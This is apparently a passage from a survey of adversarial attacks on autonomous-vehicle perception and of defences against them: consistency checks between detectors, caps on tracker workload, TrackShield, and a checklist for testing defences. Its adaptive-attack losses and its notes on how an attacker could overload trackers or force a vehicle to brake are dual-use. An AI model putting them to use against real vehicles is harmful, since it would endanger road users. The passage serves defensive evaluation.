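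The last two rows show that an attack that hides one pedestrian in a busy street barely changes the score, because the score covers the whole image. Chen and colleagues did detect a printed stop sign that fooled their test car's detector at 25 and 20 metres, but one sign in one setting is little evidence about crowded scenes. A tester should also score the area around each tracked object separately.

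Strong transfer also makes it more likely that an attack disables both networks, in which case the pipeline can raise an alarm but has no good output. A less similar pair of networks may detect fewer attacks, but one of them is more likely to keep working.

#### Attacking both networks

An attacker can add the two networks' losses and fool both at once. Chen and colleagues call this a joint attack. It does not force the networks to make the same mistakes, so they also designed an adaptive attack that maximises

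$$L = \beta L_{con} + (1-\beta)(L_{det} + L_{seg})$$

where L_con is the cosine similarity between the two networks' proposed objects before NMS, and β sets how much agreement counts. The table gives the results for a RetinaNet detector and a Mask R-CNN segmentation network.

| Attack | Detector mAP | Segmentation mAP | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On the detector | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
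| On the segmentation network | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Joint | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Adaptive | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The adaptive attack disabled both networks and raised the consistency score to more than half its clean value. With β at 0.995, the AUC was 0.95, so the defence still caught most attacks.

An attacker with a more specific goal could produce better agreement between the two networks, either by pushing both towards the same false scene or by making both report nothing. If both report nothing, N_det and N_seg are zero and the formula is undefined. An empty road gives the same output, so the defence can't treat every empty result as an attack. These attacks haven't been tested, so the AUC of 0.95 measures resistance to only one adaptive loss.

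### Limiting the tracker's workload

#### A cap before the tracker

Alongside the TrackFlood attack, Gu and colleagues propose a defence that limits how many detections can enter the tracker. A global cap admits only the K most confident boxes in each frame. A regional cap admits a few boxes from each cell of a grid, so that an attacker can't fill the tracker with boxes scattered over the image.

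The table shows the effect under a universal perturbation of 8 levels. Delay is the combined detection and tracking time as a multiple of the normal time.

| Detector | Limit | Clean detections kept | Delay under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | None | 100% | 1.08 |
| RT-DETR | 20 boxes | 70% | 1.06 |
| RT-DETR | 10 boxes | 42% | 1.01 |
| RT-DETR | 3 per region | 33% | 1.04 |
| YOLO26 | None | 100% | 1.17 |
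| YOLO26 | 10 boxes | 95% | 1.10 |
| YOLO26 | 5 boxes | 67% | 1.03 |
| YOLO26 | 3 per region | 88% | 1.09 |

For RT-DETR, the cap of ten boxes nearly eliminates an 8% delay but also discards 58% of the detections in clean video. That loss is not worthwhile at this budget, where the attack caused no missed deadlines with ByteTrack. The cap would be more useful against stronger floods, but Gu and colleagues did not test it against them. The cap suits YOLO26 better because that detector normally reports only about six boxes per frame.

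The share of detections kept does not show how many real objects remain after an attack. Suppose the detector finds four real objects with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and an attack adds ten false boxes at 0.85. A cap that keeps the ten most confident detections would keep one real object and nine false boxes. Gu and colleagues concede that an attacker who knows the cap could do this deliberately. The cap would still limit the work per frame, but the planner would lose most of the real objects.

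False tracks can also accumulate. Gu and colleagues note in their survey of latency attacks that even if each frame is limited to K detections, the pool of tracks can grow to about K times the number of frames for which the tracker keeps unmatched tracks. With a limit of ten detections and unmatched tracks kept for 30 frames, that is about 300 tracks.

#### Controls inside the tracker

*TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) addresses this build-up inside ByteTrack with an always-active guard that limits the number of tracks and detections in each of the tracker's three matching stages. The researchers set these limits from clean video. In their main test, the limits were 24 by 20, 4 by 19 and 2 by 4, so the tracker compared at most 564 pairs per frame.

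TrackShield also compares the numbers of tracks, new boxes and matches with recent normal values. If the current frame looks abnormal, it limits the number of new tracks. If at least three of the last five frames look abnormal, it also deletes tracks that meet two of three conditions: being very young, having few matches and having low confidence.

The test used SlowTrack, which computes a new perturbation for each pair of frames. On an embedded computer, SlowTrack filled the tracker with an average of 1,678 tracks and raised tracking time to 140 milliseconds. The guard alone cut tracking time to 12.6 milliseconds, but 80% of frames still missed a 50-millisecond deadline. With all three controls, tracking took 6.3 milliseconds and only 0.7% of frames missed the deadline.

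The speed comes with a large loss of accuracy. While the alarm lasts, the pruning rule deletes every new track because it is young and has few matches. Existing tracks gradually expire, and after about 130 frames the tracker holds only one or two. Under attack, the defended tracker found 28 of the 12,075 true boxes, compared with 3,812 for the undefended tracker.

MOTA does not reflect this loss. It rose from −1,544 to −0.07, close to the zero that a tracker scores by reporting nothing. Gu and colleagues argue that a poor output that arrives on time at least gives other software a chance to respond. This works only if the alarm reaches the planner, because an almost empty list of tracks could also mean an empty road.

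| | Cap before the tracker | TrackShield |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in the test | Universal, 8 levels | Computed for each pair of frames, no budget |
| Pipeline delay without and with the defence | 1.08 and 1.01 (RT-DETR, ten boxes) | 4.48 and 1.15 |
| Cost on clean video | 58% of detections | About 1 point of MOTA and 1 millisecond per frame |
| What it limits | Detections per frame | Tracks and detections in each matching stage |
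| Real objects tracked under attack | Not measured | 28 of 12,075 boxes |

The delay figures do not show which defence is better, because the attacks differ so much in strength. TrackShield reduces MOTA less on clean video at its default setting, but lowering the alarm threshold from 6 to 4 cut MOTA on clean video from 56.5 to 17.4. Its limits were also calibrated on clean frames from the same video, so the loss could be larger in a busier scene.

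TrackShield can't limit work done before matching. When Gu and colleagues applied parts of it to a tracker that also compares appearance, tracking time under attack fell from 26.7 to 10.9 seconds. Almost all the remaining time was spent computing appearance features for every detection. A cap before the tracker would limit that step, so the two defences complement each other.

Neither evaluation includes an adaptive attack. The workload limits would still hold against one, because the software enforces them whatever the image contains. An adaptive attacker would instead try to fill the permitted places with false objects, avoid triggering the alarm, or overload a step that has no limit.

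#### Single-object trackers

Workload caps do little for a tracker that follows one target, because the main risk is a corrupted template or memory. A filter that cleans each new search region cannot repair a template that the attacker altered in the first frame. A defence has to protect the first frame as well as later ones, and tests should cover attacks on the first frame alone, on later frames alone, and on both. For trackers with a memory, such as SAM 2, the test should continue on clean frames after the attack ends, to see whether the defence removes the corrupted entries or only delays the failure.

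In an adaptive test, the attacker optimises through both the filter and the memory update. Attacks on masks differ from attacks on memory entries, which suggests that a filter may restore the visible mask but still leave harmful values in memory.

### Do defences work against both tailored and generic attacks?

A network that gives the right output for every perturbation within the budget resists both tailored and generic attacks on that output. But a test tries only the perturbations that its search finds, so the tester still needs to run both kinds of attack.

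A defence that resists a generic attack can still be much less robust to tailored ones. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested DeACL against both kinds, and it resisted the generic feature attack far better than the tailored attacks.

A defence trained for one task may also fail to protect another. Croce and colleagues trained their networks only against segmentation errors, so a depth head added to the same backbone would need its own test. A feature attack on the shared backbone is a useful additional test because it could reveal weaknesses in heads that the training did not cover.

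The two tracker defences have each been tested against only one kind of attack. Gu and colleagues tested the admission cap on universal perturbations and TrackShield on image-specific ones. Swapping the attacks would show whether the cap discards even more of the real objects under a stronger attack, and whether TrackShield's monitor reacts to a weaker flood that builds up slowly.

The consistency check can probably detect a universal perturbation more easily if the perturbation affects the two networks unevenly. But an attacker could optimise one fixed pattern to hide the same class from both. How an attack changes the outputs therefore matters more for detection than whether its pattern is universal.

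### Judging a claimed defence

A tester can use the following procedure for any of these defences:

1. Write down what the defence promises: a correct output, an alarm or a limit on processing time. State the attacks and budgets it is supposed to cover.
2. Measure the cost on clean video from the pipeline's own camera. Include small objects, false alarms per hour and added milliseconds, because an average accuracy score can hide all three.
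3. Confirm that the attack works without the defence. In the TrackShield tests, Gu and colleagues required it to increase the number of tracks by at least half. One of seven videos failed this check, so they excluded it from the average improvement.
4. Recompute the attack on the defended pipeline. Replace steps that have no gradient with smooth approximations, and add a loss term for every alarm the attacker has to avoid.
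5. Average the gradient over many random draws if the defence is random. One example is random vertical resizing, which reduced NMS time by up to 90% on an attacked detector in a study that Gu and colleagues cite.
6. Look for signs of a failed search. Accuracy should fall to zero at a very large budget, and a perturbation transferred from another model should not do more damage than the white-box attack.
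7. Run a tailored attack, a task-agnostic attack, a universal perturbation and random noise at the same budget, and score every output of the pipeline.
8. For a certified defence, check the proof's assumptions against the real system, especially the largest patch and the number of patches. Report the share of images for which the guarantee holds.
9. Test what the vehicle or robot does after an alarm or a missing output. If it brakes every time, an attacker may be able to stop it simply by triggering the defence.
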